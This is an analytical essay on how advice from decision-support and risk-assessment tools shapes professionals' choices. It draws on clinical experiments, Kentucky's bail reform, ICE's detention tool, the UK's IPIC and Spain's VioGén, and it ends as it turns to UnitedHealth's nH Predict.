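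Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the studies were chosen by reasonable criteria, but they doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. That may be too pessimistic, but it is a good reason to look at how professionals perform on tasks closer to their own work.

### Recommendations that did little harm when wrong

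In the trauma experiment, the odds of a correct decision were 1.44 times as high with recommendations as without them, although the uncertainty range, 0.96 to 2.14, includes 1, which would mean no difference. The recommendations were right 75% of the time, which is below the accuracy at which the two displays tie in the invented example. If clinicians had behaved like the people in that example, they should have done better without recommendations.

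The timing of the recommendations may explain why the wrong ones did so little damage. Clinicians listened to a spoken report of about 90 seconds on an injured child and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The recommendation appeared only at the end of the report. In about a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared.

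Clinicians who saw a recommendation rarely changed their answers. They saw a correct recommendation in 203 decisions and switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 15. They saw an incorrect recommendation in 71 decisions and switched from the right answer to a wrong one in 2. Some others waited for the recommendation before answering, so these counts may miss some deference.

A recommendation that arrives after people have made up their minds works more as a check than as an instruction. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* quotes an emergency physician who found a conflicting recommendation useful even when it was wrong, because it "forces me to stop and think". The pilots had less opportunity to use a recommendation this way, since they needed the information to choose their response.

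Some clinicians also wanted recommendations because they found descriptions unclear. In interviews before the experiment, one physician imagined seeing "medium risk" on the screen and asked, "is it recommended, or is it not?" Clinicians may spend time wondering what the tool's makers meant by a description without adding any independent judgment.

A larger experiment gives more reason to doubt that less directive advice is always safer. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied 228 critical care physicians in the United States. The physicians decided how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give in up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Some received a single recommended treatment. Others received two or three options to consider, or one to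 three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without AI. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

| Advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who received the single recommendation did best, even though it was usually wrong. Their advantage was statistically significant over physicians who saw options to avoid but not over unaided physicians, so the tool may not have helped at all. Still, there is no sign that the most directive format did the most harm.

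The physicians deferred to some extent. They chose the exact treatment that the tool named in 26.8% of cases, while unaided physicians chose it in 8.0%, and they were not clearly more selective when the advice was poor. But they also adjusted bad advice, which seems to have protected them from it. The possible treatments formed a grid, with fluids along one side and blood-pressure medication along the other. When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose a treatment next to the recommended one 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% for unaided physicians. That increase could be due to chance, but the neighboring treatments were optimal far more often than those further away. When the recommendation was good, physicians chose a neighboring treatment less often than unaided physicians did.

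People can adjust advice only when there is an option between following it and rejecting it. A physician can give a little less fluid than the tool recommends. A hotline worker choosing between the police and medical help has no middle option, and neither does a pilot who has to push the controls forward or pull them back. This could be one reason why wrong instructions did more damage in the hotline and pilot experiments.

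The recommendation may also have made physicians more careful. One wrote that it felt "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision", and so spent longer thinking about the patient. Only seven physicians reported such an effect, though five of them were in the single-recommendation group. Of those who saw options to avoid, 23 wrote that they would rather see what to do.

The sepsis experiment does not compare a description with an instruction, since "avoid this treatment" is also advice. The formats also named different treatments, so they differed in content as well as wording. For the break-even example, the main lesson is that the 40% and 60% can't be assumed. How well people cope with a wrong output has to be measured for each task, and a more directive format might even have the higher percentage.

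The study by Sivaraman and colleagues also confirms that a tool's overall accuracy can be misleading for some patients. They first tested the tool on the records of 6,928 earlier patients, where its recommendations were associated with better results than the treatments the patients had received. That advantage disappeared for patients who could reasonably have been treated in widely different ways. Doctors most wanted help with these patients, so a hospital that chose a format based on the overall result would be relying on the wrong number for them.

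### Descriptions that people followed anyway

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that a mistaken description can influence physicians, although the crisis experiment might suggest that professionals can easily disregard one. An AI system incorrectly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug to be more effective for them, whatever they thought of AI in general or of the system's reliability. The classification did not instruct physicians to give more doses, though it was an obvious reason to do so.

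In the crisis experiment, a participant who saw a flag for violence could reread the call and look for signs of violence, but a physician can't tell by looking at a patient how sensitive that patient is to a drug. If this difference explains the results, a description protects people from a tool's mistakes mainly when they have their own evidence about the thing it describes. An experiment that gave the same physicians "give extra doses" instead of "highly sensitive" would show whether an instruction would be even worse.

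Listing several possibilities doesn't necessarily stop people from following wrong advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared formats for AI advice in radiology, including a standard output and a differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that could explain the findings. When the top-listed diagnosis was wrong, physicians still followed it in 63.3% of cases if the explanation was correct and in 80.0% if the explanation was also wrong. With the standard output, they followed the wrong diagnosis in 25.0% and 30.6% of cases.

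This result may be surprising, because a list looks less directive than a single answer. Perhaps physicians felt that a tool that had considered several diagnoses had already ruled out the others. The figures measure matches, which can occur without deference. The language model may also have made more believable mistakes in some formats than in others.

People's responses can also change with practice. Benk and Miller gave participants ten practice puzzles with feedback, then ten more without it. Those who received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, demanded less evidence in the second set than in the first. Those who worked without AI, or explored evidence without a recommendation, showed no such change. The crisis experiment had eight calls and the sepsis experiment at most six cases, so neither could show how staff would respond to the same wording after months of use.

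## Why Kentucky judges changed their bail decisions when a recommendation was added

Kentucky's bail judges had to answer for bad outcomes, unlike participants in the crisis and sepsis experiments, which used invented patients. Albright's study of the state's bail reform covers about 131,000 real cases and comes unusually close to showing what happens when professionals who already have an assessment also get a recommendation.

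A pretrial officer, who worked for the court, phoned a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail. The judge decided on bail in a few minutes and could either release the defendant without money bail or demand a payment. McKay describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 who could not pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

The officer could also tell the judge the defendant's risk level, but not the score behind it. Factors such as another pending case (7 points) and having no verified local address (2 points) raised that score. The law that recommended release without money bail took effect on June 8, 2011. It applied to the roughly 90% of cases that scored below the high-risk cut-off of 14 points, and the rest had no recommendation. The scoring did not change during the period Albright studied, from March 18, 2011 to June 30, 2013.

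A judge who already knows that a defendant's risk is rated "moderate" learns nothing more about that risk from "moderate, release recommended." If recommendations worked only by informing people about risk, the law would not have changed judges' bail decisions.

### Two ways to estimate the effect

Albright first compared defendants who got the new recommendation with high-risk defendants, who did not. For example, if releases without money bail rose by 17 percentage points in the first group and by 2 in the second, the estimated effect would be 15 points, because whatever caused the 2-point rise presumably affected both groups equally. Economists call this method differences-in-differences.

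The actual estimate was also about 15 percentage points, from a starting rate of 31%, so releases without money bail rose by about half. They rose at every score from 0 to 13. The increase was 14.8 percentage points for defendants who scored 0, whose starting rate was 60%, and 10.1 percentage points for those who scored 13, whose starting rate was 18%.

The roughly 150-page law also required the police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offenses. This changed the mix of cases that reached judges, which could have distorted the comparison, so Albright left those offenses out of the data for both periods.

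The second method compares defendants near the cut-off. Those with 13 and 14 points are much alike, but after June 2011 only those with 13 received a recommendation for release. The release rate was then 12.7 percentage points higher just below the cut-off than just above it.

Two other differences at the cut-off explain part of that gap. Judges hear "moderate" for defendants just below it and "high" for those just above, and the share of defendants with an earlier felony conviction jumps from around 40% to 60% at a score of 14. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from 12.7 leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 were released without money bail, so this is a relative increase of about 40%.

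### Judges who had not been using the score

The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which they could previously skip. Some judges may therefore have started to hear the level and the recommendation at the same time, so the 6.2 points could include the effect of both.

Albright looked at the other cut-off, between low and moderate risk, to find out how often judges had been using the level. The law recommended release on both sides of it, so a gap in bail decisions there should reflect only the words "low" and "moderate."

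| Gap in releases without money bail, in percentage points | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between low and moderate risk | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Between moderate and high risk | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |

If the level has the same effect on every judge who hears it, judges had been using it in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9), and it was new to them in the other 20%.

The 20% of cases where the level was new could account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. Before the law, judges used the level in 80% of cases, and it produced a gap of at most 6.5 points at the higher cut-off. If they had used it in every case, the gap would have been at most 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 points, and 20% of that is 1.6 points. This leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of roughly 30% to 40% on the starting rate of 16%.

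This range is for marginal cases, and the 50% rise is for all low- and moderate-risk defendants, so the range does not correct the earlier figure. The two are easy to confuse because Albright's March 2024 version reported a 50% effect for marginal cases, and McKay's article gives the same figure for defendants just below the cut-off. The lower range comes from the April 2025 version.

The range also depends heavily on the 80%, which is uncertain. Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, and the change of 2.0 points at the lower cut-off could be due to chance. If judges had been using the level in only half of cases, then by the same arithmetic the level could account for 6.5 points, more than the whole effect. This worst case assumes that earlier felony convictions made no difference to judges, but it shows that the lower end of the range is less secure than it looks.

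Another check does not depend on the 80%. About 7% of cases involved a misdemeanor charge and a defendant with a score of zero, meaning no convictions, no pending cases and no missed court dates. A judge could easily see that these defendants were low risk without the word "low". Their rate of release without money bail still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%.

This is the most persuasive of Albright's results. The law probably changed what judges were willing to do about a risk they already understood. It is unlikely that they had misjudged the risk of so many people with clean records until they saw the risk level.

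### Cover for a visible mistake

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced judges' "liability." This means damage to a judge's reputation rather than the danger of a lawsuit.

Judges who care about their reputations have a reason to set money bail too often, because the public sees only one of the two kinds of mistake they can make. If a judge releases a defendant without money bail and the defendant then commits a crime or misses court, the mistake is obvious. If the judge sets money bail that the defendant can't pay, nobody will ever know whether the defendant would have behaved well. If the defendant pays and then commits a crime, the judge's caution looks justified.

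The recommendation partly protects judges from blame. As Albright told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature" once the legislature has recommended that choice.

Albright puts this into a simple model. Let p be the chance of misconduct if the judge releases the defendant, and M the blame the judge would then face. Let q be the chance that money bail leads to detention, and D the cost that the judge attaches to detaining someone. The judge sets money bail when the expected blame from release is greater than the expected cost of detention:

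p × M > q × D

Rearranged, that is

p > (q × D) / M

Some invented numbers show how the recommendation fits in. Suppose detention costs the judge 1, blame for misconduct costs 4, and money bail leads to detention half the time. The judge then sets money bail for anyone whose risk is above

(0.5 × 1) / 4 = 12.5%

If the recommendation cuts the blame from 4 to 2.5, the line moves to

(0.5 × 1) / 2.5 = 20%

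The recommendation changes the outcome only for defendants whose risk falls between the old threshold for money bail and the new one. A defendant with a 15% risk would have faced money bail before the law and goes free after it, although nobody's estimate of the risk has changed. A defendant at 10% would have gone free anyway, and one at 25% still faces money bail.

Moving the threshold for money bail could make decisions better or worse. If misconduct does about 2.5 times as much harm as detention, fear of blame had made the judge too strict, and the recommendation corrects this by reducing that fear. If misconduct does four times as much harm, the original threshold was right, and the judge now releases people who should have faced money bail. Albright estimated effects on bail decisions, not on what defendants did afterwards, so the estimates don't show which ratio is closer to the truth.

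### When departing from the advice is what costs

McLaughlin and Spiess, whose *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* also supplied the idea of an implicit recommendation, model a mistake as worse for a judge who went against advice, whereas Albright models it as less bad for a judge who followed advice.

Suppose that jailing someone who would have behaved costs 1, and releasing someone who commits misconduct costs 3. With no recommendation, the judge jails anyone whose risk is above

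1 / (1 + 3) = 25%

Now suppose a tool recommends jail, and the judge expects to suffer an extra 6 if a defendant released against that advice commits misconduct. The line drops to

1 / (1 + 3 + 6) = 10%

A recommendation to release works the other way. If jailing someone needlessly against that advice costs an extra 1, the line rises to

(1 + 1) / (1 + 3 + 1) = 40%

McLaughlin and Spiess's version fits Kentucky less naturally than Albright's. Their extra penalty would encourage release only if judges worried about jailing someone needlessly, and the public almost never finds out about that mistake. Their version better suits a recommendation to detain, because a judge who ignores that advice could end up in the news.

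They also offer a psychological reason. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, and they judge both against a reference point. If a recommendation sets that reference point, a judge might dread a mistake made by departing from it, even if nobody else would ever know.

Their model shows what could go wrong when people defer for such reasons. Suppose a tool recommends jail, but the judge has spoken to the defendant and, after taking the recommendation into account, puts the risk at 15%. The judge would release the defendant if the line for jail were 25%. If deference lowers the line to 10%, the judge jails the defendant, and what the judge learned in the conversation doesn't affect the decision. If this happens often enough, people can make worse decisions with recommendations than without them. That could not happen if they treated a recommendation purely as information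 and interpreted it correctly.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the tool issue a particular recommendation less often if people are afraid to go against it. The tool could also display "don't know" in borderline cases, leaving people free to use their own information where it matters most.

Judges in Kentucky probably had less information to disregard when they deferred to a recommendation. They decided bail by phone, without the defendant on the call, and relied mainly on what the officer reported. Judges in most other states hold bail hearings in person, so the same amount of deference could do more harm there.

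The two models also make different assumptions about the judge. For their main results, McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the judge and the tool's designer agree about how bad each mistake is, so a pull toward the recommendation can only make decisions worse. Kentucky's legislature evidently disagreed with its judges and wanted to change how they weighed the two mistakes, so the law was meant to pull them toward the recommendation.

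### Other explanations for the same decisions

Albright found that judges released more people after the law, even though their information about risk had hardly changed. That rules out new information as the reason, but Albright inferred the role of blame without measuring it, and several other explanations remain possible.

Take the earlier example, in which cutting the blame from 4 to 2.5 moved the line from 12.5% to 20%. Suppose instead that the blame stays at 4, but the law persuades the judge that detention is worse than the judge had thought, so its cost rises from 1 to 1.6. The new line is

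(0.5 × 1.6) / 4 = 20%

Or suppose that the judge's opinions and the blame both stay the same, but having to explain a departure from the recommendation adds 0.3 to the cost of setting money bail. The new line is

(0.5 × 1 + 0.3) / 4 = 20%

The defendant with a 15% risk goes free in all three cases, so bail records alone can't show which one happened. All three may have happened to some degree.

**The recommendation came from a legislature.** Judges may have followed it because they thought elected lawmakers should set bail policy, or because the law convinced them that Kentucky was jailing too many people. Comparing low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones doesn't rule this out, because a judge who wanted to jail fewer people would start with the less risky defendants, whom the risk level identifies.

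The legislature's role also makes it harder to apply the result to other tools. After researchers found racial bias in the health care tool that used cost as a proxy for need, the company behind it replied that its recommendation was "just one of many data elements" used to select patients. Albright answers that Kentucky's judges also had plenty of other information, and the recommendation still changed their decisions. This is a fair reply to the idea that a recommendation is harmless if people have other information to consider. But a software company has no authority over doctors, and it may not be able to take the blame for their decisions as a legislature can for those of judges.

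**A judge who overrode the recommendation had to give a reason.** Even a brief reason, such as "flight risk," meant admitting to the officer that the judge was departing from the recommendation. A judge with no particular reason to do so might have found it easier to go along, though the effort of saying a few words could hardly have deterred anyone by itself. If having to make this admission was what mattered, a tool that judges could ignore silently would have less influence.

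The reform therefore changed the content of what judges heard, the official backing behind it and the consequences of overriding it. Its effect is little evidence that the wording mattered. Judges might have responded the same way if the officer had said "the legislature considers this risk low enough for release" instead of "the legislature recommends release."

Albright seems to have become more cautious about the cause in at least one version of the abstract. The April 2025 version attributes the change to reduced liability, while an undated version on the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis website refers only to "changing the cost of certain decisions." The broader phrase fits the evidence better because it also covers the trouble of giving a reason and a change in how judges feel about detention.

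### Signs that judges do think about blame

Some evidence from outside Kentucky makes the blame explanation more believable. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Part of the criticism was that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. In New York, judges reportedly told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. The New York case is less useful as a comparison, because a judge who has no choice isn't following a recommendation.

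Interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, reported in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), suggest that judges also use scores as cover. Under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny, they cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. But a judge who decides first and then looks for a score to cite is not deferring to the score. The score makes the decision easier to defend but does not change it, whereas in Kentucky the decisions changed.

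Elections offer a more direct test because they bring more scrutiny while the tool stays the same. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that, just before the vote, judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct rates barely changed. This pattern could mean that judges fear blame for ignoring advice, or simply that they get tougher before elections, since a tougher judge would detain the same defendants without the recommendation.

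This evidence covers what Kentucky's judges decided. It does not include their own accounts of whether they felt less responsible for releasing people when the law recommended it.

### Recommendations that were wrong by accident

Research on sentencing avoids one problem with the Kentucky evidence, which is that many things changed on the same day. Sentencing guidelines recommend a punishment based on the facts of the case. Judges may often agree with the guidelines without deferring to them, because they consider the same facts.

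In *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) used mistakes in calculating sentencing recommendations to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the case itself. Two defendants might have the same record and the same offense, so the guidelines call for six months for both, but someone adds up the second defendant's points incorrectly and the judge sees a recommendation of nine months. If judges tend to give longer sentences to defendants like the second, the recommendation must be responsible, since nothing about the case explains the difference.

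According to Albright, recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low affected sentences. This supports the general conclusion from Kentucky with a quite different method. Neither a new law nor a change in public mood can explain the effect.

It also suggests that judges don't always notice when a recommendation is wrong, even though they know the facts it is supposed to reflect. But it doesn't show why they follow recommendations. A judge who sees "nine months" may follow it for protection from criticism, or because they believe the guidelines' designers had good reasons for that number. The guidelines also had official backing, so we can't tell from them how judges would treat advice from a private company.

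### Less money bail, but little change in who was in jail

The Kentucky law had a large effect on bail decisions and a much smaller one on the number of people in jail. Megan Stevenson first studied the law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), looking at the combined effect of its changes, not the recommendation alone. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, close to Albright's figure of 15. It also cites Stevenson on how judges later returned to their earlier habits. In a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no impact on incarceration rates.

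These findings can all be true. Albright counted only the first bail decision in each case, and many people who face money bail pay it and go home. If 15 more defendants in every 100 avoid money bail, but 10 of them would have paid it, only 5 fewer people stay in jail. In Kentucky the officer had to tell the court about anyone who had not paid within 24 hours, and the judge could then change the bail. So without the recommendation, some of the people it helped might still have left jail a day or two later.

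The return to old habits is harder to explain by judges' fear of blame, because the legislature's recommendation should have kept protecting them for as long as it stood. Perhaps judges learned from a few well-publicized crimes that the public would blame them anyway, or perhaps much of the early effect came from the attention that a new law attracts and faded with it. Albright's main estimates average over the two years after the law and stop just before Kentucky replaced the scoring tool in July 2013, so they can't show how much of the effect lasted beyond then.

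Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges varied widely in how closely they followed the recommendations. This is consistent with the blame model, because a judge with a safe seat needs less protection from blame than one who expects a close election. But disagreement among judges about bail would also produce such differences.

Even the average judge overrode the recommendation in about half of the cases where it applied. After the law, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 points, from 31% to about 46%. Without the recommendation, judges would have set money bail in about 69% of these cases. They changed their decision in 15 of every 69 cases where they would have set money bail, a deference rate of about 22%.

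## Advisory outputs that professionals rarely overrule

Kentucky's judges overrode the recommendation to release in about half of the cases where it applied, so the recommendation clearly left the decision to them. The tool used by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also officially produces a recommendation, but the officers who decide whether to detain immigrants facing deportation almost never override it when it recommends detention.

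Advice can come close to being a decision when the people who could reject it almost never do. But a low override rate has several possible causes. Staff may agree with the tool, or they may defer to it. Their superiors may leave them little freedom to depart from it. The designers may have adjusted the tool until it gave the answers that staff wanted. ICE's records contain signs of all these causes.

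### A tool that stopped recommending release

ICE introduced its Risk Classification Assessment nationwide in January 2013. An officer enters a person's criminal record, immigration history and answers to interview questions. The software rates the person's danger to the public and risk of absconding as low, medium or high, then looks up the two ratings in a grid.

*Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) published the scoring rules after years of requests and a lawsuit. In the first version, the software recommended release for most people with two low ratings. It recommended detention for people with a high rating on either scale, usually with the option of bond. For the remaining combinations, it made no recommendation and displayed "supervisor to determine." In every case the officer recorded whether they agreed, and a supervisor made the final decision. Supervisors had to explain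 any departure from the recommendation in writing, but they did not have to look at the factors behind the recommendation.

The tool recommended release for the last time on June 5, 2017. The Department of Homeland Security said it had removed this option to bring ICE's procedures into line with an executive order on immigration enforcement, according to Defense One (2018). Officers and supervisors could still release people, but from then on the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases and referred the rest to a supervisor.

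Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions made just before and just after the tool changed. People ICE arrested a few days apart should be similar, so a sudden jump in how it treated them suggests that the new version had an effect. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%, so about five in every hundred people stayed in detention when they would probably have been released under the old version.

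Officers became slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain. But Hausman also found that supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release, which partly offset this change. Officers' power to depart from the tool has less effect if supervisors tend to reverse those departures.

Before the change, officials overrode the tool's release recommendations well over half the time but virtually never overrode its recommendations to detain. Hausman knows of no court where judges follow detention advice so consistently, and suggests that the reason may be that ICE officers lack the independence of judges, who do not need a supervisor's approval for each bail decision.

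### What else changed in 2017

ICE also changed how the tool scored the risk of absconding, and Hausman could not separate the effect of the new scores from that of the new recommendations. An officer who saw "medium risk, detain" where the old version would have displayed "low risk, release" received both a new assessment and new advice. Kentucky kept its scoring the same when it introduced a recommendation, so the Kentucky study is better evidence about the effect of recommendations alone.

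The new version also referred cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, and it recommended detention for many people for whom the old version would have made no recommendation. Releases could therefore have fallen because the new version no longer recommended release, because it recommended detention more often, or because risk scores were higher.

*Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020), prepared for a lawsuit, analyzed records of 20,433 decisions by ICE's New York office. The table covers only people the tool rated low risk on both scales. The figures for the two parts of 2017 come from subtracting Hausman's yearly totals from his totals for the periods before and after the change.

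| Period | Low-risk people | Tool recommended release | Released or offered bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 331 | 234 (71%) | 215 (65%) |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 (64%) | 30 (24%) |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 (73%) | 47 (42%) |
| January 1 to June 5, 2017 | 155 | 148 (95%) | 32 (21%) |
| June 6 to December 31, 2017 | 89 | 0 | 4 (4%) |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 5 (3%) |

Much of the fall from 2016 came before the tool changed. In the first five months of 2017, the tool recommended release for 95% of these people, but officials detained most of them anyway. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) argues that officers began to disagree with release recommendations in February 2017, soon after President Trump took office, and that the new version of the tool then made their practice official.

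The later drop from 21% to 4% would be expected if the release recommendation had still been protecting some people. But the tool seldom recommended that New York's officials detain anyone in this group. In 2018 it did so for 19 of the 163 low-risk people and referred the other 144 to a supervisor. Since only five of the 163 got release or bond, supervisors must have detained at least 139 people for whom the tool had made no recommendation.

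Officers had no recommendation to defer to in those 139 decisions, but an office policy of detaining nearly everyone would explain them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker* recounts that in 2020 a federal judge found that the people suing ICE were likely to prove its New York office had such a policy. ICE denied having one and said that its officers used their discretion in every case. The judge ordered the office to return to individual assessments.

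None of this refutes Hausman's national estimate, because a policy that had been spreading since February would not by itself cause a sudden drop in early June. But it does show that following the tool does not fully explain what officers did in New York. Agencies can also change policy by changing software, without much publicity, which is why Hausman argues that they should announce such changes.

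The dispute in New York outlasted that version of the tool. ICE settled the case in 2022 and agreed to consider release for everyone the settlement covered. In March 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers alleged that, between January 2024 and February 2025, the office had released one person and offered bond to no one, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* reports that a judge has since ordered ICE to comply and extended the monitoring.

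In a separate memo, ICE takes the position that many detainees can be released only through a special permission called parole, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants*. A recommendation about ordinary release would have no effect for anyone the memo covers.

### How officers' dissent had shaped the tool

The officers had also influenced the tool. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, studied 1.4 million ICE cases from 2012 to 2016, when the agency used 19 versions of the software. Under an early version, officers dissented in about a third of the cases that the tool rated low security risk and about a fifth of those it rated high. Under a version from 2015 and 2016, they dissented in about a fifth of the low-risk cases and only 2% of the high-risk ones.

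Officers may have grown used to the tool, but ICE had also been editing it to reduce disagreement with it. The agency judged the tool partly by how often staff overrode it, according to Koulish and Evans. That gave the designers a reason to find out what supervisors preferred and build those preferences into the tool.

In January 2014, ICE lowered the maximum public safety score for low risk from 4 to 3 and the minimum score for high risk from 12 to 9. A person with a score of 4 therefore went from low to medium risk with no change in their record. ICE also reclassified drug possession, except for marijuana, from low to moderate severity. Evans and Koulish point out that two traffic offenses within five years became enough for a medium rating, which ruled out a recommendation to release.

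The same revision also produced more release recommendations for people with no criminal record who had family or other local ties, a group that supervisors were evidently more willing to release. Both the harsher and the more lenient edits were meant to bring the recommendations closer to what supervisors were already deciding.

Such editing can raise the agreement rate without changing any of the officers' decisions. Suppose the tool recommends release for 100 people, and officers release 40 and detain 60. They agree with the tool 40% of the time. The designers then adjust the scoring so that the tool recommends detention for exactly those 60. If the officers make the same 100 decisions as before, the agreement rate rises to 100% because the designers fitted the tool to those decisions, not because the officers deferred to it.

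Staff may often accept a tool's advice because the tool is accurate, or because it has learned their habits, including the bad ones. The second possibility matters most when an agency defends the tool by citing how often staff accept its advice. If the tool has learned their habits, its recommendations add official backing to decisions that staff were going to make anyway.

### Having to explain only one of the answers

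ICE required a written explanation for any departure from the tool's recommendation. In June 2017, ICE changed the tool so that it could recommend only detention. The rule stayed the same, but supervisors now had to justify releasing a person in writing, while they could detain the same person without a written explanation.

The department's inspector general later checked how well staff justified these releases. According to a summary of the June 2024 report in HSToday, a trade publication, the tool recommended detention for 339,478 people in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and ICE released 11,754 of them, about 3.5%. The inspector general examined a sample of 266 of these releases and found that 190, or 71%, lacked a sufficient justification.

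The sample contains only people whom ICE released, so it can't show how often the duty to explain deterred officers from releasing someone. If an officer decided that a release was not worth the paperwork, the case counts as agreement with the tool. Staff often got by with a poor explanation, but that doesn't establish that the duty was a minor obstacle. The published figures also don't include a matching check on detentions, so they can't show how many of those were well justified.

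The 3.5% also needs care, because the law requires ICE to detain some people whatever their risk. In New York, about 35% of people assessed between 2013 and 2019 were subject to mandatory detention, according to Koulish and Evans. If the same share applied to the inspector general's figures, and all the releases came from the remaining 65%, staff would have overridden about 5.3% of the recommendations that they were free to reject:

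11,754 / (0.65 × 339,478) ≈ 5.3%

The override rate is still very low, but ICE often detained people without using the tool. In fiscal year 2023, it ran no risk assessment for 79,977 of the 244,376 people it detained, or about a third. Completion rates ranged from about 25% in Denver to 100% in New York. Because some offices detained most people without consulting the tool, the low override rate does not show that the software controlled who was detained.

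The British Home Office has built a similar imbalance into its Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool. The tool recommends which immigration cases officials should act on and what they might do, such as pursuing a person's return to another country. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training manuals for the tool, and The Guardian described them in November 2024. An official can accept a recommendation about a person's return by clicking a button, but has to give a written explanation and tick boxes for the reasons when rejecting one.

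The Home Office describes IPIC as a rules-based tool for prioritizing work, and says that a person remains responsible for every decision. Privacy International fears that officials will approve recommendations automatically because rejecting one takes more effort. That is a prediction, and there seems to be no public figure for how often officials reject IPIC's recommendations. Even a very low rejection rate could mean either that officials were approving recommendations automatically or that most of the recommendations were sound.

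Requiring officials to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation can be sensible, because it discourages careless rejections and leaves a record that others can check. But when only rejections require a reason, an official who is unsure has an incentive unrelated to the case to accept the recommendation. The Home Office could ask for a short reason either way, or ask officials to record their own view before they see the tool's recommendation. Both would take time, and officials might start pasting in stock phrases.

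### A risk level that sets how much protection someone gets

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate how much danger a woman still faces from a partner or former partner she has reported for violence. They answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether he used a weapon, and the software assigns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. Spain's Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, in *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), describes this as assessing and managing a level of risk, so VioGén's output is labeled an assessment, not a recommendation.

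The level largely determines what the police do next. Under rules from 2019, each level came with a standard set of protective measures and a deadline for reassessment, from 7 days at high risk to 90 days at negligible risk, according to Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that women at the extreme level could get 24-hour surveillance, while those at the lower levels got mainly follow-up calls. Because the level determines how much protection a woman receives unless someone changes it, VioGén's output is closer to a decision than that of many tools that explicitly recommend an action.

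Police officers can overrule VioGén and are trained in when to do so, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Spanish officials told the New York Times in 2024 that police accept the system's risk level about 95% of the time. ABC News quotes Gemma Galdon, whose organization Eticas audited VioGén externally, as mentioning a range of 95% to 98%, but only in describing what would follow "if" police accepted the level that often.

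This rate might understate the officers' influence. They fill in the questionnaire, so an officer who is worried about a woman could count an ambiguous threat as a "yes" and get a higher level. An officer who doubts her could do the reverse. Neither choice would show up in the override rate. This can happen with any tool whose users supply its information.

Accepting a risk level that is too low can be fatal, as the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes. But we can't tell from one death whether officers should overrule VioGén more often, because their own estimates might have been worse. Professor López-Ossorio, whom ABC News also interviewed, argues that the tool reduces bias in officers' subjective judgments, and says that officers with long experience of it tend to trust it.

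VioGén is still in use, but it has changed since most of these figures appeared, so the older acceptance rate may no longer hold. A second version went into service in October 2024, and a new protocol took effect on July 1, 2025, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, 2025). In November 2024 the system had more than 100,000 active cases, and about 85% of the women were at the levels that bring little protection, so even a small share of wrongly accepted low ratings would affect thousands of women.

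### A "guide" to how long a patient needs care

The American insurer UnitedHealth has used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients leaving the hospital will need further care, for example in a nursing home. The tool makes its estimate by comparing a patient with past patients. UnitedHealth says that the tool is a guide to help staff tell families and care providers what a patient may need, and that it is not used to decide coverage.

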